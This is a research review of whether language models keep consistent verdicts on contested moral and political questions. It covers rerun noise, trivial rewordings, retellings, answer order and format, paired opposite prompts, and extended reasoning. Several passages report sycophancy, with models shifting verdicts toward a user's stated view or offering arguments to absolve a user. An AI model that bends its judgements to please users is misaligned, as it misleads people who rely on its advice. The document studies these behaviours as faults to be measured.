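# Whether language models hold stable verdicts on contested claims across framings and sessions

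## The pattern, the terms and three explanations

Large language models are programs that generate text in reply to text. People use them to look things up and, increasingly, to ask for judgements, such as whether a war is just, whether a tax is fair or what a disputed clause in a constitution means. A claim is contested when informed people disagree about it and no agreed procedure settles the matter. A model's verdict is the answer it gives when a user asks whether a claim is true, right or justified. Verdicts on contested claims often change during a conversation. These changes are hard to interpret, since people also change their minds in conversation, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes to be agreeable.

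### A ventilator and two patients

Suppose a hospital has run out of ventilators during a pandemic. A patient who has been on one for two weeks has a 20% chance of survival. A new patient would have a 70% chance with a ventilator and will probably die without one. May the hospital move the machine from the first patient to the second?

In an invented exchange, a user asks a model the question, and it answers no because the first patient still needs the machine and doctors should not abandon care they have begun. The user replies that in an emergency a hospital should judge by the number of lives saved. The model now answers yes, since the new patient is much more likely to live. The next day the user asks the original question in a new conversation, with the same wording, and the model answers no again.

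Looking up the right answer would not have helped, because people who have studied the question disagree. Cameron, Savulescu and Wilkinson (2020), in *Is withdrawing treatment really more problematic than withholding treatment?*, argue that the hospital may move the ventilator, because arriving first is not morally relevant and a doctor who leaves the machine where it is withholds it from somebody else. British doctors were getting contradictory advice at the time. The Medical Defence Union told its members to obtain a court ruling before withdrawing life-saving treatment that was in a patient's interests, while the British Medical Association saw no ethical difference between withdrawing and withholding treatment. In the United States, Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020), in *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, found public guidelines in 26 states, of which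 22 discussed withdrawal. They called the supposed equivalence of withholding and withdrawing a "more unsettled" principle than that of saving the most lives. In 2022, German lawmakers forbade doctors to take intensive care already allocated to one patient and give it to another during shortages caused at least partly by a communicable disease. The Federal Constitutional Court voided the rule in 2025 because the federal government lacked the power to regulate triage, but it did not decide whether the ban itself was acceptable, as the Library of Congress explains in *Germany* (2025).

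Lay people tend to favour reallocating ventilators, but they don't all agree. *Which factors should be included in triage?* (Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues, 2020) put such choices to 763 people in the UK, and majorities of 58% to 86% would withdraw treatment from a patient with clearly worse odds. Somewhat fewer chose the patient with the better prognosis than when neither patient was yet on a ventilator, so respondents gave some weight to treatment having begun. Some participants in the deliberations described in *Influence of Community and Culture* objected to any reallocation as unfair to a patient who has already met the criteria for a ventilator.

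Real models do reverse themselves on questions like this one. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model for its position, had it debate another model for ten rounds, and asked again. They illustrate this method with a ventilator dilemma. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. Both models date from 2025 and have successors. The figures combine moral dilemmas with requests that one of the two debating models had refused on safety grounds, so they don't measure only changes in moral verdicts.

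People ask chatbots whether to report a colleague or break a confidence, and institutions use models to help with ethics consultations and case triage. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) argues that a model's verdict depends on how the user words the question. If so, the advice also depends on the wording, and users cannot tell this from the reply's confident tone.

### How a model produces a verdict

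A language model writes its answer one fragment of text at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next fragment and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and on its context, which is all the text available to the model when it answers. The context includes the earlier turns of the conversation, any standing instructions and any notes that a memory feature retrieves.

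Geng and colleagues treat a stated position *y* on a question *x* as a draw from a probability distribution, p(*y* | *x*). After further text *c*, the position is a draw from p(*y* | *x*, *c*), and a shift is the difference between the two distributions. In the ventilator exchange, *c* contains the user's sentence about lives saved and the model's own first answer, which can matter a good deal. *Same Facts, Different Updates* asked models to divide a medical resource between two people, then added one sentence of contrasting patient information. In three of the four models, the added sentence moved the allocation differently depending on whether the model's earlier response was still in the context, often in opposite directions.

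A language model samples its answer at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts even when nobody pressures the model to change its answer. If a model answers no with probability *p*, two independent runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% when *p* is 0.9 and 50% when *p* is 0.5. The noise floor is the share of verdicts that change when a researcher reruns the identical prompt. The flip rate is the share that change when the researcher alters the prompt, and it means little until it is compared with the noise floor. On many moral questions the floor seems to be low. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) drew 21 first verdicts from each model on each of 240 short moral stories. All 21 agreed on 175 to 223 of the stories, depending on the model. But 21 matching answers are compatible with a model that would give the other verdict up to 13%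 of the time.

Pretraining on a large body of text sets a model's initial weights, and post-training then adjusts them, in part by rewarding the kinds of answer that people prefer. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) summarises one account in which pretraining leaves a model able to produce many characters and post-training selects one of them, the helpful Assistant. Post-training can change a model's stated opinions as well as its manner. In the same paper's questionnaire about the general character of the world, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B rated the world as less good, less safe and less alive after post-training than before. This compares only one pair of models, but it suggests that post-training partly shapes a chatbot's opening verdict. Post-training can also include neutrality training, in which developers train models to decline to take sides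 on contested public questions.

As Lopez-Sola and colleagues note, a prompt or a dialogue influences a model through its context without changing its weights. A session is one conversation with its own context, and a new session starts without the earlier turns unless a memory feature supplies them.

### Three kinds of claim

Studies of changing answers often mix questions that differ in what could settle them. The ventilator case contains three relevant kinds. Whether the German court voided the triage rule is a checkable fact. Whether reallocating ventilators would save more lives over a whole pandemic is a disputed empirical claim. Cameron and colleagues predict that doctors who cannot withdraw treatment will hesitate to start it, leaving machines idle while patients die. Evidence could confirm or refute this prediction, but reasonable forecasters may disagree until they have that evidence.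 Whether the hospital may move the machine is an evaluative claim, and two people who agree on every fact and forecast could still disagree about it.

The mixture matters because models behave very differently across kinds of question. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with extended reasoning switched off. A scripted user pushed a wrong answer or a one-sided stance for three turns. By the last turn, the models had adopted the user's answer in 1.3% of conversations about easily checked facts, 13.1% of those about contested policies and 77.0% of those about personal choices. An average over the three would hide these differences. Questions about contested policies are themselves mixed, since a dispute over rent control, for example, is partly about what rent control does and partly about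 what matters.

When a model changes its answer about a checkable fact, a researcher can score the change as a correction or an error. Researchers can't score changes on evaluative claims this way because, even if there are moral truths, no method of establishing them is generally accepted. They can use existing labels as an answer key, but that means adopting the assumptions behind the labels. Huang and Zhang took their stories from a dataset with consensus labels but did not treat the labels as the truth.

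Researchers instead measure consistency. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's verdict on a dilemma stays the same under changes that should not matter, such as the order in which the user presents the considerations, and leaves aside whether the verdict is right. The paper compares a model that fails this test to one that computes 3 + 1 as 4 and 1 + 3 as 5, where we can tell that something has gone wrong without reading the working. A change of framing alters how a question is put but not the facts or the issue, so it should not change a consistent model's verdict.

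A model can be consistent in this sense and still change its verdict. Tennant and colleagues stress that moral reasoning is defeasible, meaning that new considerations can make an acceptable conclusion unacceptable. For example, a person should keep a promise to meet a friend for coffee, but not after learning that their child has had a medical emergency. The user's contribution in the ventilator exchange, "Judge by lives saved", is harder to classify because it adds no fact about the patients but is more than a rewording. It is an evaluative framework, a standard from which one can derive a verdict, and much of the dispute is about whether a model should change its verdict when a user proposes one.

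### Stability, correctness, neutrality and stubbornness

A stable verdict is not necessarily a good one. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained with rewards for the quality of its moral arguments. After training, the model committed to verdicts more readily and more stably, but it was less accurate on a test that scores answers about fables against a single reference moral. It also accepted users' framing more often than before, so a model can become steadier in some ways and easier to sway in others.

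A model can also appear stable because it stays neutral. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, Grok 4.3 endorsed the user's side of a contested policy in 0.4% of conversations and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 51.4%. Yang and colleagues attribute resistance on these questions to neutrality training. A low rate is therefore not enough to show that a model has firm political views, since a model that declines to take any side scores as well as one that consistently holds its own. Researchers need to establish that a model has a verdict before they can test whether that verdict is stable.

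A model can also be stubborn, meaning that it fails to change its verdict when it should. *AGM-Bench*, a test built on a formal theory of how a rational agent revises its beliefs, found what it calls severe belief inertia in leading models, which kept using information after it was retracted. Tennant and colleagues also count it as a fault when a model ignores relevant new information. They found one possible instance in Claude Opus 4.6. On dilemmas facing AI agents, a new reason in favour of the proposed action moved its verdict by only 0.15 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, whereas on everyday dilemmas new considerations moved some models' verdicts by as much as 0.66. Claude did respond to new reasons against acting, so it may be cautious about what AI agents do rather than rigid in general.

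A low flip rate therefore needs explaining as much as a high one does. *FIGS* (2026) criticises an earlier benchmark, SycEval, for labelling every changed answer as sycophancy and so confusing justified updates with capitulation. Huang and Zhang make the same objection to flip rates generally.

### Three explanations

In the ventilator exchange, the model revised its answer because of information in the context. The neutral term for this is in-context updating, regardless of who supplied the information. There are three explanations of why a model would do this, and different ones may apply to different models or questions.

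One explanation is sycophancy, in which the model moves toward the user's view more than the support offered for that view warrants. Yang and colleagues link it to preference training, because people tend to favour answers that agree with them. If this explanation is right, the model should shift its verdict toward the user's view whichever side the user takes. An opinion stated without an argument should shift the verdict nearly as much as an argument does, and the same argument should shift it much less when the user attributes it to someone else and rejects it.

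A more charitable explanation is that the two answers never conflicted because each was a framework-relative verdict. On this reading, the model answered "no" by whatever standards it applies by default and "yes" by the standard of lives saved. If so, its verdict should follow the content of the standard even when the result displeases the user, and it should be able to state which verdict belongs to which standard.

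The remaining explanation is that neither answer reflects a belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) lends this some support. It counts a system as having a belief to the extent that assuming the belief helps predict the system's behaviour, and it judges the beliefs of language models to be far more dependent on context than those of people or animals. If this explanation is right, verdicts should change with wording, order and stray text even when no user has expressed a view or proposed a standard, and a verdict in one setting should be a poor predictor of the model's choices in another. The experiments in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) are evidence against the strongest version of this explanation, since attributing beliefs to models helped predict their decisions, at least in one-off problems.

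The model's return to "no" the next day does not help to choose among the three explanations. Under each, the model reversed its answer because of something the user added to the context, and a new session does not include that addition.

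## Verdicts when only wording, order or answer format changes

A model can reverse its verdict even when nobody argues with it. To study this, researchers change something that gives no reason for either side, such as a remark about the weather, the order of two considerations or the labels on the answers, and count how often the verdict changes. Since the user hasn't expressed a view or proposed a standard, frequent changes would suggest that the verdict doesn't reflect a belief. But researchers have to compare that count with how often the verdict changes when the prompt stays the same.

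### Rerunning the same question

The simplest way to find the noise floor is to ask twice and count disagreements. With more reruns, a researcher can use normalised entropy, which measures how widely a model's verdicts spread over the available categories:

NE = −(1 / log *K*) Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

Here *K* is the number of categories and *p*ₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict *k*. NE is 0 when every run agrees and 1 when the runs divide evenly across all categories. Suppose a model chooses among five verdicts in 15 runs, giving one verdict 12 times and another 3 times. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so −Σ *p* log *p* is 0.50 in natural logarithms. Dividing by log 5, which is 1.61, gives an NE of about 0.31. A split of 14 to 1 gives an NE of about 0.15.

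Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, computed this for 200 everyday disputes, with 15 runs each. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.055, Qwen2.5 72B 0.093 and DeepSeek V3 0.157. A model would average about as much as DeepSeek if one of its 15 verdicts on every dispute differed from the other 14, though a few widely split disputes could have the same effect. All four models have newer successors. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable fragments of text, to 0.4. The noise would probably be greater at a higher setting.

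A noise floor measured on a single day can also be too low. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked GPT-4o whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, which would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. On 5 March 2026 the model answered yes in 30% of 1,000 runs. Nine days later the same dated version of the model, given the same prompt, answered yes in 14% of 100 runs. The rate was stable within each day. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed a safety filter outside the model, but he could not rule out other causes. A researcher who runs the original prompt one week and the altered prompt the next could therefore mistake a change made by the company for an effect of wording.

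### Trivial edits and a different narrator

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took their disputes from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. They collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write eleven altered versions of each. Three versions had a trivial edit that removed a background sentence, changed an incidental detail or added an irrelevant one. Two retold the story, one in the first person without the forum's slang and the other in the third person about "the main person". The other six added a persuasive cue, such as a line where the narrator says most people think they overreacted.

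The four models then blamed the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or asked for more information. The researchers compared each of these 129,156 verdicts with the model's most common verdict in three runs of the original post. Overall, 12.4% differed from it.

| Model | Original posts on which three runs disagreed | Flips after trivial edits | Flips after persuasive cues | Flips after retelling |
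|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the trivial edits had little effect beyond noise, since the 7.5% flip rate falls within the models' self-disagreement of 4% to 13%. This comparison overstates the models' stability. The noise floor counts posts on which three runs were not unanimous, whereas a flip is a single new run that departs from the majority. If a model gives one verdict with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, three runs will fail to agree 27% of the time, but a fourth run will depart from the majority of the first three only 12% of the time. For a model that wavers between two verdicts, a floor measured the same way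 as flips would be between a third and two thirds of the published one. GPT-4.1's flip rate exceeds even the published floor. Trivial edits therefore probably change a few verdicts.

Retelling the story changed far more verdicts than noise can explain. In 37.9% of all the disputes, the verdict stayed the same after trivial edits but flipped when Gemini retold the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva infer that models treat the narrator's perspective as morally informative. But in their results, the third-person retelling flipped 27.3% of verdicts, and the first-person retelling, which keeps the same narrator, flipped 21.3%. Most of the effect therefore appeared without any change in point of view.

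Other things changed in both versions. Gemini rewrote the whole text, usually in a more neutral register, and the models answered a differently worded question with different labels. For example, "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" The instructions defined the forum's label as being at fault, but the two questions differ in ordinary English, since somebody can be at fault for a careless mistake without being an asshole. A model trained on many threads from the forum may well apply the forum's standards only when the text resembles a forum post.

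Readers also have some reason to judge a third-person account differently. People who describe their own quarrels have a stake in the outcome, and a sensible reader allows for that, whereas a neutral narrator seems to have none. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their retellings may subtly alter who seems to have acted, and with what intent. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict, but one found unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8. The 24.3% is therefore best taken as an upper limit on how often a retelling changed a verdict without changing the evidence.

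Among the persuasive cues, having the narrator insist on their innocence raised the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. If the models were simply siding with the narrator, that share should have fallen. In one post, a man had tried to talk his girlfriend out of a cup of caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of his question, all three switched to blaming him, and Claude called him "paternalistic". Reports of other people's opinions moved verdicts in the expected direction. A line saying that others thought the narrator was wrong raised narrator blame by 4.3 points.

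### Why close cases flip most

Normalised entropy (NE), which measures how divided a dispute's reruns were, partly predicted which verdicts would flip after edits, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.49 within individual models. At an NE of 0.05, the fitted chance of a flip was 15% to 25%, depending on the model, and at 0.4 it was 35% to 55%. Verdicts that blamed neither party or both parties flipped about half the time, compared with 8.9% of verdicts that blamed only the other party. These rates are too high to average out to the overall flip rate of 12.4%, given that 55.6% of verdicts blamed only the other party, so their ranking is more reliable than their exact values.

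A simple model explains the pattern. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, writes the probability that a model endorses a course of action as

*p* = σ((θ ± *m*) / *s*)

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. The stance θ runs from −1, firmly against, to 1, firmly for. The pull of the question's form is *m*, added or subtracted depending on which form the researcher uses, and *s* sets how gradually the model moves from one verdict to the other. Take *m* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.2. If the model has no leaning (θ = 0), it endorses the action 62% of the time under one form and 38% under the other. If it leans strongly in favour (θ = 0.8), the figures are 99% and 97%. The form of the question pulls equally hard in both cases but only matters in the first.

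A flip rate depends on the cases the researcher picked as well as on the model. A benchmark of close cases will produce many flips even if the model's leanings never change.

Huang also tested whether models have such leanings. He gave 20 moral dilemmas, on matters such as assisted dying and sacrificing one person for several, to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 23 configurations. In separate conversations he asked for ratings in 24 equivalent ways, varying the numerical scale, its direction, the wording and which of the two courses of action the model had to rate. The resulting stances differed by only 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, and each model ranked the dilemmas in much the same order however he asked. He also let the models state a decision in their own words, and a second model classified the answers. These decisions correlated closely with the ratings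 (median correlation 0.87).

Yes-or-no questions about the same dilemmas were much less reliable. Changing the form of these questions moved some models' answers by as much as 0.9 on the same scale, so a single yes or no is weak evidence of a model's position. The more reliable results still indicate that something fairly stable lay behind these models' verdicts, which counts against the strongest version of the view that the models have no underlying beliefs.

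### The form of the question and the answer

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested the answer format. They gave the four models 1,200 original and altered posts in three further formats. The first required an explanation before the verdict. The second moved the instructions into the system message, the standing instructions that precede the user's text. The third contained only the post, with no request for a verdict. On the original posts, the first two formats changed 22.8% and 22.5% of verdicts, and the third changed 55.0%. The rates varied widely by model; moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude's.

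Only 35.7% of model-scenario pairs received the same verdict in all three formats. This figure seems to include the free-form replies, for which a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged who the reply blamed. On a validation sample, GPT-4.1-mini matched one human rater 47.5% of the time and the other 55.9%, so some of the apparent changes in verdict are its errors. On unaltered posts, about 65% of verdicts stayed the same across the three formats that asked for a verdict. The sample also contained equal numbers of the four main verdicts, so the verdicts that change most easily made up a far larger share of it than they do of the forum. The format effects are real, but the paper's claim that they are larger than the effects of retelling is uncertain.

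When the prompt asked for a verdict first, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases. When it contained only the post, their free-form replies did so in 9.2% of cases and mostly offered sympathy and practical advice instead. This difference need not mean that the verdict changed, since a friend may console somebody after a quarrel and still say, if asked directly, that they were in the wrong. But most people describe their problem to a chatbot without asking for a categorical judgement, so the verdicts in such experiments may differ from what users usually read.

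Himmelreich's trolley experiment shows how hard it can be to tell a new wording from a new question. GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time to "Should I pull the lever?" and 99% of the time when asked whether pulling it was morally permissible. It rarely answered no to the first question. In 69% of runs it refused or gave no clear answer, so the second wording mostly turned non-answers into yes. In the footbridge case, where saving five people means pushing a man to his death, GPT-4o-mini endorsed pushing him in 7% of runs when asked what the user should do and in 92% when asked what was permissible. Himmelreich treats these wordings as equivalent, but an act can be permissible without being what someone should do, so the two answers are compatible.

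GPT-4o-mini answered yes to the original trolley prompt in 100% of runs. It also answered yes when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its consistency here came from a preference for the word "yes" rather than a view about the trolley problem.

The labels on the options can also change a model's answers. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) tested earlier models on complex moral questions. According to the Royal Society's summary in Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements*, small changes such as labelling the options "Case 1" instead of "(A)" influenced the answers. In Huang's experiments with yes-or-no questions, Gemini models favoured the first option, while Claude models with a sizeable preference favoured the last. The same model could lean the other way with other labels, so an evaluator cannot correct for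 order by assuming that a company's models prefer one position. It is safer to run every order and average the results.

### The order of reasons and the number of messages

In a DeepMind-led study, Tennant and colleagues examined the effect of order within longer conversations. They took 200 dilemmas without an obvious right answer, half from everyday life and half about risky choices facing AI agents. They split each dilemma into a scenario, a reason for acting and a reason against. A scripted user then presented these parts to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, and finished by asking, "So what do I do?"

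The script varied four things:

- which of the two reasons came first
- whether the user gave them in one message or two
- whether the user said they should act, said they should not, or expressed no view
- what the user added later: nothing, a relevant new consideration, an irrelevant remark, or either of these in capital letters

These variations make 60 conversations for each dilemma and model, or 48,000 in all. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated every reply on a scale from −1 (clearly recommends not acting) to 1 (clearly recommends acting). On a sample of replies, its ratings exactly matched human ratings 86% of the time, compared with 94% between the two human raters.

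Reversing the order of the reasons flipped the recommendation on whether to act in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the reasons over two messages instead of one flipped it in 10% to 24%. Tennant and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and used one random seed per model, which reduces noise, but hosted models can still vary between runs. Without repeated runs of the same conversation, we can't tell how many of these flips would have happened anyway.

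The direction of the changes is better evidence, because noise should push verdicts both ways equally. When the user gave the reasons in separate messages, all four models leaned toward whichever came last. If the reason against acting came second, the odds of a more favourable rating were 32% to 40% lower than if it came first. When both reasons were in one message, the corresponding difference was 2% to 9% and was not statistically significant for any model. This recency effect seems to explain much of the effect of splitting the reasons. When the reason against acting came second, splitting them made all four models less favourable to acting.

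The structure of the conversations suggests why recency matters only across messages. In the one-message version, the model sees both reasons before it replies and can weigh them together. In the two-message version, it first replies to the scenario and one reason. The user then raises the other reason, and the model's second reply is likely to concentrate on it, so the most recent discussion is about one side when the user asks what to do. In one published conversation, a tourist asks Claude whether to expose a resort's unethical practices, mentioning the pleasant holiday first and the exploitation of local people second. Claude's second reply is almost entirely about the exploitation and what to do about it.

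Tennant and colleagues mention two other possible explanations. A user who brings up a reason later may seem to be arguing for it, so the recency effect may be partly sycophancy, with the model responding to a hint about the user's view. Or transformers, the type of network these models use, may be poor at tracking a developing situation. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but researchers could do so by scripting neutral replies in the model's place or by having the user attribute the second reason to someone the user disagrees with.

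Stating the user's view explicitly had a smaller average effect. Here the researchers replaced the model's first reply with a question asking what the user thought, and the user answered that they should or should not act. On average, the verdicts of GPT-5.4 and the two Gemini models moved toward the user's view by 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale. Some individual verdicts moved by as much as 1.5 points. Claude's verdicts did not shift significantly. On the AI-agent dilemmas, its average moved away from the view of users who opposed acting, though this could be chance.

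The models sometimes adjusted their justifications too. After a user leaned toward buying cheap sweatshop goods for a charity event, Gemini 3.1 offered arguments that would "absolve" the user of guilt. A judge model found such language more often when the user had stated a view. It also found some when the user had not, so the language alone does not reliably indicate deference.

New relevant considerations moved verdicts much more than the user's opinion did. On everyday dilemmas, even Claude, the least responsive of the four models, shifted by up to 0.4 points. Capital letters and remarks about the weather made no practical difference. The models evidently responded to reasons and not to irrelevant details, although the timing of a reason affected their verdicts too much.

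Claude's lower responsiveness is hard to interpret because the new considerations could be extreme. It was most marked in the AI-agent dilemmas when a new reason favoured acting. Gemini 3.1 wrote the considerations to oppose the model's current answer by introducing a time limit or a physical constraint. In the resort conversation, the tourist suddenly said that they had two hours left and that armed guards were searching every guest's devices. Claude advised the tourist to stay safe and report the resort from home, adding, "Each round of this conversation has escalated constraints to justify inaction." Tennant and colleagues suggest that Claude may have suspected a test. They also note that Gemini 3.1 both wrote the new considerations and rated the models' replies, which may have made Gemini models look more responsive than Claude.

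### Public policy, paraphrases and languages

Political questions make it harder to tell whether models have views of their own, because a model can answer many of them by following a general ideological leaning. *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) therefore uses issues that divide people within the same political camp, such as sex work and nuclear power. Both positions on each issue are normal somewhere. For example, Germany has closed its nuclear power stations, while France still runs its own. The models answered on a five-point scale between the two positions, so they could declare indifference but not support both.

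Both large and small models rarely declared neutrality and were often incoherent. When they took stances, those stances were remarkably similar. This fits the idea that models have firm leanings on some issues and weak or no leanings on others, though the models may agree only because they learned from similar text. The lack of neutrality is surprising because Grok 4.3 rarely endorsed the user's side of a policy dispute in the conversations that Yang and colleagues ran. Perhaps neutrality training affects what a model says in open conversation more than which option it picks on a scale.

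Paraphrasing a question can change a model's political verdict. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) covers international disputes such as those over Kashmir and the Kuril Islands. Every model tested changed its stance at least once after a simple paraphrase, and a Mistral model reversed its stance in 11 cases. On the direct questions, GPT-4o and GPT-5 took identical stances on every issue. A single change over a long list of questions could easily be chance. Eleven reversals are harder to attribute to chance, but they still need to be compared with reruns of the original wording.

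Translation is a larger change than paraphrase. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared the probabilities that a base model and three fine-tuned models gave for one of two positions on claims about Russia and Ukraine. The models differed most when the prompts were in Russian. Answers were most stable on prompts about the denial of atrocities in Bucha. They were less stable on cultural and linguistic questions, where one model, Lapa, gave 40% to 60% in Russian while the others converged on 65%.

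*Friend or Foe?* ran each prompt five times and got identical values because it used greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next token. The noise floor of zero therefore doesn't show how close the model was to a different answer.

Switching languages also gives a model information that a paraphrase does not. The model may reasonably infer something about where a Russian-speaking user lives, and its Russian training text comes from different writers with different views. A verdict that differs between languages may therefore reflect what the model learned in each, not only the question's wording. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, say there is still little evidence on how political bias varies across languages, so results on one war and a few open models may not generalise.

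### Whether extended reasoning steadies verdicts

Many models can now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which should make their verdicts more stable if the flips come from answering too quickly. In Himmelreich's results, whether reasoning models were more stable than GPT-4o depended on the dilemma. On the trolley problem, OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o3-mini answered yes in 86% to 100% of runs under all four wordings, while GPT-4o ranged from 14% to 100%. On the footbridge case, GPT-4o never endorsed pushing the man, while o3-mini did so in 2% of runs under the original wording and in 71% when the prompt described the scenario in full. Part of that gap comes from refusals, since o3-mini declined to answer the original wording in 86% of runs and never declined the full description.

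Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran four reasoning models (o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Claude with extended thinking) on their 1,200 posts. Overall, these models flipped 19.4% of verdicts, not much less than the 22% to 28% that ordinary models flipped between the structured formats. The comparison is loose because most of the reasoning models were not simply the ordinary models with reasoning switched on.

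In some of their reasoning, the models checked their conclusions against the facts or reconsidered their first impression. Disputes that prompted such checking under all three formats kept the same verdict across formats only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% for disputes that prompted none. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call QwQ-32B's reasoning performative because it often reconsidered but was still the least stable of the four models. However, when one model checked its answer on a dispute, the others usually did too, so difficult disputes probably cause both the checking and the changes in verdict. In that case, the correlation doesn't show that checking is useless.

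Tennant and colleagues tested four newer models in their default thinking modes, and they still showed the recency effect. Huang made a more direct comparison by running the same models with different amounts of reasoning. With thinking off, Claude Opus 5 was sensitive to the answer word, its position and its label. With maximum reasoning, all these effects were small, while the model's underlying stance on the dilemmas shifted by only 0.06 on the scale from −1 to 1. Reasoning did less to remove such effects in GPT-5.6 Luna. At every level of reasoning effort Huang tried, Luna favoured the affirmative verdict both when asked whether it approved of an action and when asked whether it opposed it.

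## Verdicts when the question is put from opposite sides

People often ask questions that assume an answer. One user might ask a chatbot why rent control fails, while another asks why it works. A paired-prompt test imitates this by asking a model to explain why it believes a claim, asking it in a fresh session to explain why it believes the opposite, and comparing the answers. Neither prompt needs to contain an argument. A model with a firm view should reject the assumption in one of the prompts.

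### How VAL-Bench scores a pair of answers

Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) built *VAL-Bench*, a set of 114,745 such pairs, from English Wikipedia. They collected sections with headings typical of controversies, such as "Criticism" and "Scandals". They used an open model, Gemma 3 27B, to help discard sections without a real dispute and to write two prompts from each remaining section, both beginning "Explain why". About a quarter of the issues are political. Some issues are minor, such as the quality of film remasters or a tax exemption for India's Formula 1 race.

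In one pair of prompts, the model must explain why it believes that sweatshops are a net negative for workers' well-being and, in a separate session, why it believes that they are a necessary and even beneficial part of development in poor countries with high unemployment. One model condemned sweatshops in both answers. Another wrote in one session that they trap workers in exploitation, and in the other called them a "crucial stepping stone out of extreme poverty". The second model's answers clearly diverge, but the two claims in the prompts are not strict opposites, since an industry could harm its workers and still help a country to develop.

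A judge model reads both answers and scores their agreement from −2 (complete disagreement) to 2 (complete agreement). Refusals follow a separate rule. If the model declines to take a stance in both answers, the pair scores 2. If it declines in only one, the pair scores 0, whatever the other answer says. Gupta and colleagues convert the mean score into a figure between 0 and 100, which they call Pairwise Alignment Consistency:

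PAC = (mean score + 2) × 100/4

Suppose a model contradicts itself completely on one issue (−2), takes the same side twice on another (2), refuses one of the two prompts on a third (0) and refuses both on a fourth (2). The mean is 0.5, so PAC is 62.5. Counting only the two issues where it answered both prompts would give a PAC of 50. Refusing both prompts scores the same as taking the same side twice, so a model that refused every prompt would score 100.

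The judge is usable, but its scores span a narrower range than human scores. On artificial pairs designed to agree completely, it gave a PAC of 81.5, while human annotators gave 99. On pairs designed to contradict each other, it gave 8.1 and the annotators gave 3. A model that answered every prompt and never contradicted itself might therefore score only about 82.

### The gap between model families

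The scoring rule above and the figures below come from the October 2025 version of the paper. Gupta and colleagues revised it in January 2026 and now describe the benchmark as a measure of belief consistency. The revised abstract reports consistency rates of about 10% to 80%, with only Claude models scoring high, so the ranking at the top has not changed. The models in this table date from 2025 or earlier and have successors.

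| Model | PAC | Pairs with one refusal | Pairs with two refusals | PAC on the remaining pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.8 | 30.4% | 15.1% | 70.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 8.7% | 2.4% | 69.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 66.1 | 9.6% | 3.2% | 66.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 42.9 | 2.4% | 0.3% | 42.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.6 | 11.7% | 0.5% | 29.9 |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 24.5 |
| GPT-5 chat | 19.5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 19.5 |
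| GLM-4.5-Air, before post-training | 7.4 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 7.3 |

Removing the pairs that include a refusal leaves the gap between Claude and GPT models almost unchanged, as the last column shows. That column can be calculated from Gupta and colleagues' other figures because every pair with a refusal has a fixed score. The result suggests that refusals do not drive much of the variation between models, although Gupta and colleagues say they do. Refusals contribute most to the score of Claude 3.5 Haiku, at 30 of its 69 points, but its remaining answers were just as consistent.

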